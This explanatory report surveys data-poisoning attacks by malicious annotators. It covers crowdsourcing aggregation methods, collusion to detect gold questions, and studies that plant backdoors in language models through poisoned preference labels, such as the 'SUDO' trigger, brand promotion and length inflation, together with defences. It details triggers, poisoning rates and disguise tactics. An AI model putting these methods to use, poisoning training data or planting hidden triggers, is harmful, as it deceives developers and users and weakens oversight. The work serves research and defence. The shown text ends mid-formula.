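Evidence on how much damage malicious annotators could do to a dataset comes mainly from experiments. Researchers usually add simulated malicious workers to a real dataset labelled by paid workers, then count how many final labels change. The result depends largely on label aggregation, the method a requester uses to combine several workers' answers into one label.

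### Majority vote

The simplest method is to ask several workers about each item and keep the most common answer. Suppose the requester assigns workers at random from a large pool, honest workers are always right, and colluders all give the same wrong answer. With three labels per item, the colluders win an item if they supply at least two of them. If f is their share of the pool, the chance of this is:

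3f² × (1 − f) + f³

At 10% of the pool, that comes to 2.7% plus 0.1%, or 2.8% of items. The same calculation for other cases gives these shares of items won:

| Colluders' share of the pool | One label per item | Three labels | Five labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 40% | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |

Extra labels protect well against a small group but poorly against a large one. The one-label column applies to projects such as Anthropic's 2022 preference dataset. One person with 40 accounts would make up 10% of the apparent workers in a pool of 400.

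Real workers also make honest mistakes, which help the colluders. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) puts the average reliability of normal workers in two real datasets at about 80%. If honest workers answer yes-or-no questions wrongly 20% of the time, independently of one another, a majority of five is wrong on 5.8% of items before any attack. Colluders who make up 10% of the pool raise this to 13.8%, an increase of eight percentage points, compared with 0.9 points if honest workers made no mistakes.

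The colluders do much better if they can choose their items. In a job with 1,000 items, five labels per item and 100 workers who each label 50 items, ten colluders supply 500 labels. Under random assignment, they outvote the other workers on about nine items. If workers can pick their own tasks, the colluders can assign exactly three people to each target and outvote the others on 166 items. Changing the number of labels per item makes little difference to this attack. With three labels per item, the same ten people would supply 300 labels, need two per target, and control the result on 150 items.

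Even under random assignment, colluders can benefit from telling each other which items they were assigned. If they lie only on items where they hold a majority, they still decide the label on about nine items, but only about 26 of their 500 labels are false. They also always vote with the majority, so a requester who checks how often each worker agrees with the majority would see nothing wrong.

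### Weighting workers by reliability

Majority vote counts a careful worker and a careless one equally. The Dawid-Skene model, a common alternative, estimates how reliable each worker is. For yes-or-no questions, it gives each worker two scores: how often they say yes when the true answer is yes, and how often they say no when it is no. The requester does not know the true answers, so the program starts with a rough guess and alternates between two steps:

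- It uses the workers' current scores to calculate the probability that each item's true answer is yes.
- It uses those probabilities to recalculate each worker's scores. The first score, for example, is the share of probable yes items to which the worker answered yes.

The program repeats these steps until the numbers settle, then labels an item yes if its probability is above 50%.

For example, two workers with scores of 60% say no and one with scores of 90% says yes. If yes and no are equally common overall, the program compares these two products:

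yes: 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144

no: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036

The probability of yes is 0.144 ÷ (0.144 + 0.036), or 80%, so one good worker outvotes two mediocre ones.

This method copes well with a worker who always gives the wrong answer. Once that worker's scores have fallen to 10%, the model counts their yes as evidence for no, as strong as a no from an honest worker with scores of 90%. A worker who answers at random ends up with scores near 50% and has almost no influence.

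Recent simulations confirm Dawid-Skene's advantage over majority vote. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, a 2026 paper on price statistics, simulates twelve annotators, two of them adversarial. With five labels per item, majority vote recovered 87.3% of the correct labels and Dawid-Skene 94.4%. When mediocre annotators replaced the two adversaries, Dawid-Skene's lead shrank from 7.1 percentage points to between 3.0 and 3.5.

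In *STABLEVAL* (2026), a study of human ratings of AI systems, Dawid-Skene also had the lowest error with up to 40% adversarial annotators, while majority vote became much worse. But every method still ranked the systems with more than 98.8% accuracy, so errors that would harm a training set may matter little to someone who only wants to know which system is better.

These results partly depend on how the adversaries behave. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) reports a test in which researchers scrambled all the labels of up to half the annotators. Every method withstood a few such annotators. Dawid-Skene generally did better than the paper's own models when few annotators had scrambled labels and worse when many did. But these annotators did not choose their targets or try to look honest.

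### Malicious workers who mostly agree with the crowd

Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, designed an attack on Dawid-Skene. Their malicious workers agree with the crowd on items whose final labels they are unlikely to change, which raises their reliability scores and gives them more influence on items where the honest workers are nearly evenly split. A program chooses the malicious workers' labels, balancing changing as many final labels as possible against keeping their scores high.

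The researchers added these workers to three real datasets:

- 2,134 photographs of faces, which 64 workers had sorted into genuine smiles of enjoyment and other smiles, with about eight labels each
- 8,315 pairs of product descriptions, which 176 workers had marked as the same product or different ones, with three labels each
- 1,000 tweets about companies, which 85 workers had marked as positive or not, with 20 labels each

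When 27% of workers were malicious, the disguised attack changed nearly half of the smile labels. Two simpler attacks had only a marginal effect. In one, malicious workers answered at random, and in the other, they always contradicted the label that Dawid-Skene had inferred from the honest workers.

Two malicious workers who each labelled 250 photographs were enough to change the smile labels on at least 214 photographs, more than 10% of the total. Some of their 500 labels were false and others looked honest. An average honest worker had labelled 277 photographs, so the two did not stand out by the amount of work they did.

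The tweets were much harder to attack. Even when 27% of workers were malicious, Miao and colleagues' chart shows no more than about 2% of the final labels changing, probably because each tweet had 20 labels. The number of labels is not the only factor, however, since the product pairs had fewer labels than the photographs but changed less often. It is difficult to judge whether a smile in a photograph is genuine, and disagreement among honest workers would leave more items close to a tie.

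These are worst-case results because the attacker knew the aggregation method and every honest worker's label. Miao and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the honest labels for only some of the items, from 30% upwards. The disguised attack still beat the simpler ones, but by a smaller margin. A contractor who sees only their own tasks would have to guess which items had closely split labels.

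Tahmasebian and colleagues object to how the 2018 study measured success. It counted every changed label as a success for the attacker, even when the attack corrected an item the honest workers had got wrong. Tahmasebian's team instead measured accuracy against the true answers, and tested eight aggregation methods on the product pairs and the tweets.

The simpler attacks needed no knowledge of other people's answers. When malicious workers always lied, Dawid-Skene remained accurate against small groups, but its accuracy fell sharply once they made up more than about 40% to 50% of the workers. The model can then rate the liars as reliable and reverse the honest workers' votes. Attackers who disguised themselves by giving some correct answers did more damage to the more robust methods, which no longer detected them. Accuracy recovered when the attackers gave too many correct answers.

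Tahmasebian and colleagues also had malicious workers lie about a chosen tenth of the tweets or fifth of the product pairs and answer everything else correctly. As the number of attackers increased, overall accuracy rose while accuracy on the targeted items fell, so a requester who monitored only overall accuracy would have thought the new workers were improving the results. Dawid-Skene was among the methods that lost the most accuracy on the targeted items, although it had done well against indiscriminate lying. It gives a worker the same scores for every subject, so a worker who is honest about most tweets is also trusted on the rest.

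A neural-network method that does not give workers explicit scores resisted these targeted lies better. But when the attacker knew the method and all the other answers, no method did well, and accuracy fell to zero with a smaller share of malicious workers than under the simple attack. Tahmasebian and colleagues say such complete knowledge may not be realistic.

### Attacks on numerical ratings

Some tasks ask for a number, such as how much surprise a text expresses. Truth discovery methods combine these numbers by estimating each worker's reliability, much as Dawid-Skene does for categories. One of them, called CRH, begins with equal weights and alternates between these steps:

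- For each item, it takes the weighted average of the workers' ratings.
- It adds up the squared distances between each worker's ratings and those averages. A worker's weight is the logarithm of everyone's total divided by that worker's own total.

If all workers' squared distances add up to 10,000, a worker who accounts for 100 of that gets a weight of about 4.6, and one who accounts for 1,000 gets about 2.3.

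Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, attacked CRH and a related method, GTM, which estimates how widely each worker's errors vary. They used three datasets:

| Dataset | Workers | Items | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated ratings | 500 | 4,000 | 50,000 |
| Emotion in texts, from −100 to 100 | 38 | 700 | 7,000 |
| Temperature forecasts for US cities | 152 | 7,568 | 936,989 |

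The malicious workers also disguise themselves by giving up on targets they have little chance of moving, which makes them look reliable and increases their influence on other targets. They keep every rating within the range honest workers gave for that item, so a simple check for extreme values would not catch them.

On the emotion dataset, where ratings run from −100 to 100, 10% malicious workers raised the average error on 60 targeted texts to 93.69 under CRH. This error is the average squared distance between the estimates before and after the attack. Its square root is about 9.7, so a typical targeted rating moved by roughly ten points on the 200-point scale. Because Fang and colleagues measured error from the estimates before the attack, the error without an attack is zero even if those estimates were wrong.

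The 10% here is four malicious workers added to 38 honest ones, and each targeted text received one malicious rating and ten honest ones. In a plain average of those 11 ratings, the malicious one would have to be about 106 points from the average of the others to move the result by 9.7. The malicious rating also had to stay within the honest range, so CRH probably gave the malicious workers more weight than the honest ones. Fang and colleagues observed this weighting directly when they raised the malicious share to 20%.

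The formula may explain part of this. As Fang and colleagues present it, CRH adds up a worker's errors without dividing by the number of ratings, so a worker who rates few items looks more reliable. If the four malicious workers rated only their targets, they rated about 15 texts each, compared with 184 for an average honest worker. Their squared errors per text could then be 12 times as large as an honest worker's, and they would still get the same weight. A requester could correct this by averaging each worker's errors, but that would not stop the attack altogether, because the attack also worked against GTM, which accounts for how many ratings a worker gave.

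Fang and colleagues tested two defences. The first sorts the ratings for an item from low to high, divides them into groups, takes a weighted average of each group and uses the median of those averages. For example, the ratings 18, 19, 20, 20, 21, 22, 23 and 90 have a plain average of 29.1. With equal weights, four groups of two have averages of 18.5, 20, 21.5 and 56.5. Their median is 20.75, so the extreme rating has little effect.

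The second defence removes the workers whose absence would change the estimates most. It reduced the error more than the median did, but the requester has to know that an attack is under way and how many malicious workers there are. It could also remove an honest expert who often disagrees with everyone else.

Fang and colleagues show most of these results only in charts, but they report that the median defence still left an error of 14.57, in squared units, on the weather dataset when 30% of workers were malicious. A typical targeted temperature was therefore wrong by about 3.8 degrees. Both defences reduced the harm, but neither was reliable against a large group of malicious workers.

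### Separating colluders from honest workers

Collusion is a particular problem for these methods because many of them assume that workers make mistakes independently, as the survey *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains. Ten people who follow one instruction provide no more information than one person, even though their agreement would be good evidence if they had answered independently.

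A method in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) first sorts workers into honest and adversarial groups. It then merges the adversarial group's answers into a single set and treats that set as one additional annotator when it combines the honest workers' answers. Ten colluders therefore count as one annotator, and the requester keeps any useful information in their answers. The method depends on sorting workers correctly, which is harder if the colluders agree with the crowd on almost everything.

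### Colluding to recognise gold questions

Requesters can avoid some of these problems by testing workers with gold questions. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, showed how a group of workers could identify the gold questions. Good gold questions are expensive to write, so a requester reuses a small set with many workers but shows each ordinary question to only a few. If workers pool records of the questions they have seen, those that appear unusually often are probably gold.

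In one of the paper's examples, a job has 2,000 ordinary questions and 100 gold questions. Three workers answer each ordinary question, and every worker sees at least ten gold questions. After 200 workers have taken part, each gold question has appeared at least 20 times on average, while an ordinary question has appeared at most three times.

The researchers calculated that after 50 workers had shared their records, the group would have a more than 99.9% chance of recognising a gold question. Their simplified mathematical model does not estimate how often the group would mistake an ordinary question for a gold one. The chance of recognising a gold question falls sharply when there are more of them. A quarter of the way through a job, it was below 20% if more than 16% of questions were gold and each worker answered about 30 questions.

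Checco and colleagues then simulated the attack on records from two real jobs in which workers had classified sentences from political texts. The first job had 29,594 judgements from 336 workers, and the second had 76,183 from 230. In the simulation, every worker colluded, gave their original answers to the suspected gold questions, and guessed the rest. Their average accuracy on gold questions stayed above the 70% they needed to keep working.

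Once the group had gathered enough data, workers on the first job could finish in about a fifth of the original time if there were fewer gold questions or fewer judgements per ordinary question. *Quality Control Attack Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (2019), a shorter paper by the same researchers, describes this as an hourly wage up to five times higher. In the second job, workers saved about half the time and their accuracy fell by 4%.

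The scheme needs many participants. If only 10% of workers collude, they finish the job with about as much information as a fully colluding workforce would have a tenth of the way through. Checco and colleagues estimate that colluding would then save negligible time. Someone with a few Sybil accounts would therefore learn much less than these simulations suggest, unless each account did a lot of work.

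Some obvious countermeasures did not help much. The researchers tried always showing the gold question that workers had seen least often, but this changed accuracy by less than 2.5% and the time by only seconds. Collecting more judgements on ordinary questions also had a limited effect and cost more. A larger gold set makes the attack harder, but raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would have added an estimated 54% to the cost of the job. The researchers thought that keeping fewer workers for longer, or continually generating new gold questions, was more promising, though the latter takes careful design.

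They also tested how people would use such a tool. They recruited 244 workers to decide whether customer reviews of shoes and clothes mentioned a problem with size or fit. Some workers had no tool, some had one that marked every gold question, and others had an unreliable version. Those with the accurate tool spent more time on marked questions but did not neglect the others. After the first three pages, they answered 92.31% of the ordinary questions correctly, compared with 63.64% for workers without the tool. The unreliable version made no measurable difference.

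This suggests that ordinary workers may use such information to do better work, rather than guess as the simulated workers did. But the participants knew that the requester had supplied the tool, which may have discouraged them from cutting corners. They also had no reason to damage the data, whereas a saboteur could answer the gold questions honestly to stay on the job and give false answers to the rest.

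## Experiments with poisoned preference labels in language-model training

Preference datasets for language models often have only one label per pair, so other workers can't outvote a false label. To test how many false labels it takes to change a model's behaviour, researchers have altered public preference datasets and trained fairly small language models on them.

### How one false label changes a reward model

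For each pair of answers, the program that trains a reward model tries to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer)

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the gap between the scores into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is close to zero when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one, and it grows when the order is wrong.

Suppose someone asks how to break into a house, and the reward model scores a refusal 2 points above a set of instructions. If the annotator chose the refusal, the loss is 0.13. If an attacker chose the instructions, the chosen response scores 2 points below the rejected one, and the loss is 2.13. The training program changes the scores in proportion to the slope of the loss, which is 0.12 for the honest label and 0.88 for the false one. The false label changes the scores about seven times as much because they already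 fit the honest label well.

This advantage shrinks as the gap narrows. If 10% of the labels on similar pairs are false, the effects of the true and false labels balance when the refusal still scores about 2.2 points higher, since log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. To make the instructions score higher than the refusal, the attacker would need to falsify more than half the labels on such pairs.

A backdoor avoids competition with honest labels. If the attacker adds "SUDO" to each prompt and nobody else uses the word, every label on the few prompts containing it is false, because the attacker supplied them all. The model still needs enough examples to learn that the word matters and to apply what it learned to other subjects.

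### How the false label reaches the language model

In the second stage of RLHF, when the reward model scores the language model's new answers, the usual training method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), tries to maximise:

reward − β × KL

KL (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave before this stage. The developer sets β, which determines how heavily the program penalises this movement. In the ideal solution, each answer's probability is proportional to its original probability multiplied by e^(reward/β).

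Suppose the model originally refuses 99% of the time and gives instructions 1% of the time, and a poisoned reward model scores the instructions 2 points higher. The ideal solution then gives instructions 7% of the time if β is 1, and 36% of the time if β is 0.5. The harm done by a poisoned reward model can therefore depend heavily on β, which the attacker does not control.

Training may also fall short of the ideal solution because the model learns only from answers it writes. If it refuses 99% of the time and is trained once on each of 212 prompts with the trigger, it will write about two harmful answers for the reward model to score highly. With 2,100 such prompts, it will write about 21.

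### Rando and Tramèr's backdoor

Rando and Tramèr tested how many false labels it takes to plant a backdoor at each stage of training. They assumed the attacker is an annotator who adds the trigger "SUDO" to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful of two answers as better. To simulate the attack, they used the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 dataset, which has about 42,500 pairs of answers. In a random share of the pairs, they added the trigger to the prompt and swapped the chosen and rejected answers.

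They then trained versions of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). This table shows how often the reward model scored the safer answer higher:

| Poisoned pairs | 7B, no trigger | 7B, with trigger | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
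| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

The 0.5% row represents 212 altered pairs out of 42,500. One passage in the paper gives this share as 0.05%, which is a misprint.

Rando and Tramèr describe poisoning 0.5% of the preference data as enough to break the reward model, but at that rate the trigger did not fully reverse the model's judgement. With the trigger present, the 7B model's accuracy was 42.5%, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing. If it had reversed all its usual choices, it would have scored about 27%. When 5% of the data was poisoned, the reversal was almost complete.

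Changing the language model took about ten times as many false labels. Rando and Tramèr gave the finished models 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and used a clean reward model to score how harmful the answers were. In models of both sizes, the backdoor appeared once they poisoned 5% of the pairs, or about 2,100, and was stronger at 10%. They thought poisoning 5% might be impractical for a real attacker.

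Two changes made the attack work at a 3% poisoning rate. Running PPO over the prompts twice produced a backdoor, although it was weaker than at 5%. Poisoning only conversations about murder also produced a backdoor, but it had limited effect on other subjects. Poisoning the most harmful examples rather than random ones made little difference to the reward model.

The researchers give several reasons why the second stage resists poisoning. The attacker can't choose the answers the model writes at that stage or label them directly. With more poisoned pairs, the reward model becomes more confident in its reversed judgement, and the language model is trained on more prompts for which harmful behaviour can earn a reward. They also suspect that RLHF tolerates some false labels because honest annotators disagree so often.

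However, the second stage also made a successful backdoor more general. When Rando and Tramèr trained models on the same poisoned data, the trigger unlocked harmful answers on unfamiliar subjects after PPO, but not after supervised fine-tuning alone.

The attack depends on the developer using the same prompts in both stages, as in Anthropic's original method. If the developer collected new prompts for PPO, those prompts would probably not contain "SUDO", so PPO could not reward the language model for responding to it. The experiment also had no checks for malicious labels.

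Some of the published sample answers suggest that the backdoor would have been easier to notice than it appears from the scores. At 10% poisoning, both models replied with only three dots to several harmful prompts that didn't contain the trigger. These replies are harmless, so they don't worsen the average safety score, but anyone using the model would see that something was wrong. Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that their training process could easily produce useless text.

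### Promoting a brand

An attacker with a commercial motive might want a chatbot to praise a product in ordinary conversations, without a trigger. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this with six names, including Coca Cola, Pfizer and Shell, trying to make a model mention each name favourably in some tests and unfavourably in others.

Their attacker can add whole new pairs to a public dataset, including the answers. The researchers used Google's PaLM 2 model to rewrite good answers so that they mentioned the chosen name in the chosen tone. They then built three kinds of pairs, which taught the reward model to:

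- score the rewritten answer above one that annotators had rejected
- score the rewritten answer above a version with the opposite tone
- score a rejected answer that did not mention the name above a version with the opposite tone.

They added 2,000 pairs to the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset, equal to 4.6% of its original size. They also added 3,500 pairs, or 1%, to a much larger dataset built from Reddit votes.

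On the Anthropic data, the poisoned reward models scored the rewritten answer above the original good answer 88% of the time on average, compared with 22% for clean models. On the Reddit data, the figure rose from 65% for clean models to 90% for poisoned ones. This increase was smaller because clean models already scored the rewritten answer higher in most cases, perhaps because PaLM 2 wrote better than many Reddit users. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72% in both cases, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed the change.

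In the second stage, Baumgärtner and colleagues had their language model, Google's FLAN-T5 XXL, write 32 answers to each prompt, then trained it on the highest-scoring one instead of using PPO. They did this for three rounds. In most experiments, a single round was enough to double how often the model mentioned the name in the intended tone.

The attacker had an important advantage in these tests because the researchers also used the rewritten answers in supervised fine-tuning. This gave the model examples to imitate before the second stage began, so it did not have to find the desired behaviour by chance. Training the reward model and the language model on separate data weakened the attack. Looking for suspicious pairs was much less useful because the rewritten answers closely resembled the originals.

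### Making answers longer by changing only the labels

Many paid annotators can judge answers but have no way to add their own prompts or answers. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studied an attacker who can only reverse judgements on existing pairs of answers and wants to make a model's answers longer. Many companies charge by the token, so longer answers cost users more.

Their method, RankPoison, selects which labels to reverse in a public dataset of 330,000 safety comparisons:

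- It finds pairs in which the annotator chose the shorter answer.
- It uses a clean reward model to keep pairs whose two answers have similar scores, so that reversing them does little damage to safety.
- From those, it reverses the pairs with the greatest difference in length, up to 5% of the dataset.

The researchers used the altered data to train LLaMA-7B with PPO. Its average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens, an increase of 36%. When they instead reversed a random 5% from the pairs found in the first step, answers grew by 16%.

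The random version is closer to what an individual annotator could do, since favouring longer answers doesn't require seeing the rest of the dataset or having a reward model. But a developer would have been more likely to notice it, because it raised the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 13.7%, compared with 9.9% under RankPoison.

The researchers also tried to create a backdoor without adding anything to the prompts. They used the ordinary word "How" as the trigger and reversed labels only on questions that already contained it. The poisoned model wrote a longer answer than the clean model to 70% of questions with the trigger and 54% of other prompts. A developer could not find this attack by searching for strange words. But the effect was modest, and making answers longer may be much easier than making a safety-trained model give harmful ones.

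### Why DPO yielded to fewer labels

DPO uses a loss similar to the reward model's, but replaces each answer's score with β × log(new probability / original probability). A false label therefore directly makes the harmful answer more probable and the safe answer less probable, without the model first having to write the harmful answer itself.

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) added a trigger and swapped labels in the same Anthropic data that Rando and Tramèr used. They trained three open models with about 7 billion parameters each and concluded that poisoning 0.5% of the pairs was enough for the attack to work.

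That result depends on which pairs the attacker alters. The researchers first trained a model on clean data, then measured how strongly it had learned to favour the chosen answer in each pair. They poisoned the pairs with the strongest preferences, where a reversal would contradict the clean model most. The table gives GPT-4's ratings of how harmful Llama 2 7B's answers were with the trigger, on a scale from 1 to 5, after five passes through the data:

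| Poisoned pairs | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Poisoning a selected 0.5% of the pairs was about as effective as poisoning a random 4%. Poisoning a random 0.5% had no more effect than poisoning 0.1%. The number of passes also mattered. After two passes, poisoning the selected 0.5% resulted in a rating of only 2.09.

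An attacker who poisoned pairs at random against DPO thus needed a share close to the 5% that Rando and Tramèr found for RLHF. Much of the apparent difference between 0.5% and 5% comes from giving the DPO attacker more information. DPO may still be more vulnerable, since choosing the most harmful examples helped little in Rando and Tramèr's tests of RLHF. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two stages of learning protect it against carefully selected examples.

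This selection would be difficult for an outside attacker because it requires access to the whole dataset and a model already trained on a clean version of it. The most effective pairs also varied between models. Llama 2's had almost no overlap with those for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, which shared 22% of their top 0.5% with each other. An annotator could use a public model as a substitute, but might choose pairs that have little effect on the target model.

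Without a trigger, the attacker might need to poison as much as 25% of the data, even when selecting which pairs to poison. This fits the calculation for reward models above, because false labels without a trigger compete directly with honest ones.

Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried to find the poisoned examples with several methods from image recognition. Removing the examples that were hardest for the model to learn left most of the poisoned ones in the data. Removing the 10% that were easiest to learn caught about 60% of the selected pairs in one test, but did not work well against random ones.

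### Poisoning more than one stage

A developer may get data for different stages of training from different suppliers. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that poison the data for more than one stage. They trained Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba. The trigger was a natural sentence, "I need an honest answer, no games."

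Training began with supervised fine-tuning, which included 4,500 examples of refusals. Replacing 90 of these (2%) with harmful answers to triggered prompts gave the backdoor a success rate above 90%. Clean DPO or PPO afterwards reduced that rate to almost zero, but false labels in this later stage could restore the backdoor.

Poisoning only the preference data also worked with DPO. On the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, the backdoor succeeded 92.8% of the time when the researchers poisoned 1.5% of pairs at random, and every time when they poisoned 2%. Both poisoning rates are lower than the 4% poisoned at random in the earlier DPO study. The two studies used different models, triggers and measures of success, so it is unclear which difference made the attack easier.

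Splitting the attack between refusals and preference pairs used fewer poisoned examples than attacking DPO alone. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs gave a 100% success rate on Qwen3 1.7B. Sanderson and colleagues compare this with poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs for DPO, but the 0.5% and 1% refer to datasets of different sizes. The split attack used about 22 refusals and 425 preference pairs, compared with roughly 640 pairs for DPO alone.

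PPO was harder to poison. Altering 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect on its own. Altering 2% of the refusals as well made the attack work on the larger models, but not on Qwen3 1.7B.

This differs from Rando and Tramèr's result that 5% was enough. They also used the poisoned data in supervised fine-tuning, which Sanderson's results suggest could matter a great deal, but they report that their attack worked without this step too. The 5% figure therefore applies to particular models and training settings, and another developer's threshold could be higher or lower.

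The order of the training stages also matters. A round of DPO on clean data between supervised fine-tuning and PPO largely removed the first backdoor, and poisoning the PPO reward model no longer revived it. A backdoor planted during DPO survived better when the researchers also poisoned that reward model.

### Comparing the attacks

The table shows what each attacker could do and how the researchers measured success.

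| Study | Attacker's powers | Poisoned share | Effect | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Write prompts and choose labels | 5% of pairs, RLHF | Trigger unlocks harmful answers | Scores from a clean reward model |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Add prompts, answers and labels | 1% or 4.6% of pairs, plus fine-tuning answers | Intended mentions doubled in most tests after one round | PaLM 2's classification of tone |
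| Wang and colleagues (RankPoison) | Reverse labels, with the full dataset and a clean reward model | 5% of pairs, RLHF | Answers 36% longer | Number of tokens |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Alter prompts and labels, with the full dataset and a clean trained model | 0.5% of pairs, DPO | Harmfulness of 3.42 out of 5 with the trigger | GPT-4's ratings |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Alter prompts and labels at random | 1.5% of pairs, DPO | 92.8% success with the trigger | Manual inspection |

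The goals and measures differ, so a lower percentage does not necessarily mean a better attack. Doubling how often a model mentions a brand could still leave such mentions rare, while a backdoor that works 92.8% of the time is reliable. A shared benchmark would make comparison easier, and Fu, Sharma and colleagues have built one, PoisonBench, to assess how vulnerable language models are to data poisoning.

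The same percentage can also mean very different numbers of poisoned labels. Five percent is about 2,100 pairs in Rando and Tramèr's dataset but about 16,500 in the one used for RankPoison. The number of people it would take to supply those labels depends on how many pairs each person rates.

### Finding the fewest labels to flip

None of these experiments shows how few poisoned labels an attack needs, because a better choice of labels might achieve the same result with fewer. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a mathematical method for reducing the number. The method starts with a poisoned dataset that has the desired effect and looks for another that produces the same reward model with fewer flipped labels.

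*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyses poisoned preference labels in DPO. It uses a simplified, log-linear model, in which a fixed list of numbers describes each answer and training changes only the weight of each number.

Their method relies on the fact that, under this loss, flipping a label changes the total pull on the scores by a fixed amount, no matter how far training has progressed. In the burglary example, the honest label pulled the scores one way with a strength of 0.12, and the false label pulled them the other way with a strength of 0.88. These strengths add up to 1, as they would for any gap between the scores. The attacker can therefore calculate the effect of every possible flip in advance and search for a small set whose effects add up to the desired change.

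In the paper's model, one flip can change the total pull by at most 2β, so an attacker who wants a change of size G needs at least G/(2β) flips. With G = 10 and β = 0.5, that is ten flips. The number actually needed may be much higher, because most flips will not push in exactly the right direction.

To test their search methods, Yang and colleagues flipped seven labels in a set of 50 Reddit pairs and gave the programs only the resulting change. Two methods found the same seven labels, and the faster one took about a seventh of a millisecond. The researchers also tried it on 401 pairs with ten flips.

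They built each target from flips they had already chosen, so they knew in advance that a small attack existed. The tests therefore do not show that seven flipped labels could produce any behaviour an attacker wanted. Seven out of 50 is also 14% of the data, a higher share than in any of the main attacks in the table above.

### Making DPO less sensitive to false labels

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, calculate how much flipping the label of each preference pair could affect training. This amount is the same whether the current label is honest or false, so a defender can calculate it from data that an attacker has already altered.

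One version of their defence, Trim-K, removes the K pairs with the greatest potential effect, and another, Soft-Trim-K, keeps them but gives them less weight. Neither version is designed to identify false labels.

The researchers tested Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K on 160,000 Reddit pairs after flipping 30% of the labels. They measured how far the resulting model differed from one trained on clean data. When the attacker flipped the labels on the pairs with the greatest potential effect, the difference was 0.155 for standard DPO, 0.064 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 for Trim-K. This is an ideal case for Trim-K, which was designed to remove those pairs.

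They also tried a targeted attack based on the faster search method from their other paper, combining each defence with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The penalty alone gave a difference of 0.130. Adding Trim-K reduced this to 0.118 and adding Soft-Trim-K reduced it to 0.123, so most of the attack's effect remained.

The defence discards or weakens many honest labels. Across three datasets, the versions with the penalty did better than standard DPO when the attacker had flipped 20% to 30% of the labels. At lower rates, the lost information could do more harm than the attack. Yang and colleagues describe 30% as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real-world rates. The attacks on language models described above needed rates of only 0.5% to 5%, at which this defence helps least.

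The defender also has to guess the maximum number of false labels. If the guess is too low, the mathematical guarantee no longer applies. If it is too high, the defender throws away more good data than necessary.

### The models and annotators in these experiments

None of these experiments used a current large commercial model. The language models had at most 13 billion parameters, and most were old by 2026. The newest, Sanderson and colleagues' Llama-3 and Qwen3 models, had at most 8 billion. Yang, Xu and Lai worked mainly with simplified models that choose among existing answers, and ran only preliminary tests on small nonlinear ones.

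It is hard to predict how a larger model would respond. Rando and Tramèr found no clear difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but Sanderson and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to their combined attack on supervised fine-tuning and PPO. Neither comparison extends to the much larger models that companies sell.

Training methods have also changed. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), for example, can reward a model for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. Sanderson and colleagues point out that false preference labels cannot affect this kind of training, because it uses none. Such labels could still affect other stages of the same model's training.

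In all of the experiments, the researchers altered existing datasets rather than recruiting annotators to give malicious ratings. This removed some obstacles that a real attacker would face, such as reviewers and limits on how much one person can label, but it also removed opportunities. Rando and Tramèr could only reuse prompts and answers that Anthropic had collected from other models. An annotator working on a live project could write prompts to suit the model under attack, see how it responded, and adjust later prompts.

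## Experiments with thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback

Developers had expected the restrictions on feedback buttons and the large number of honest votes to protect a model from dishonest users. Hilel and colleagues tested this by training a small open model, Zephyr-7B, on simulated votes. The latest version of their paper is from ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

### The KTO loss

Most of the experiments used KTO, a training method that Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed for single votes because companies can collect them more cheaply and quickly than comparisons between two answers. In their tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or outperformed DPO. This makes KTO attractive to companies that have many thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

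In the form that Hilel and colleagues give, the training program tries to reduce this loss for each vote:

loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z₀))

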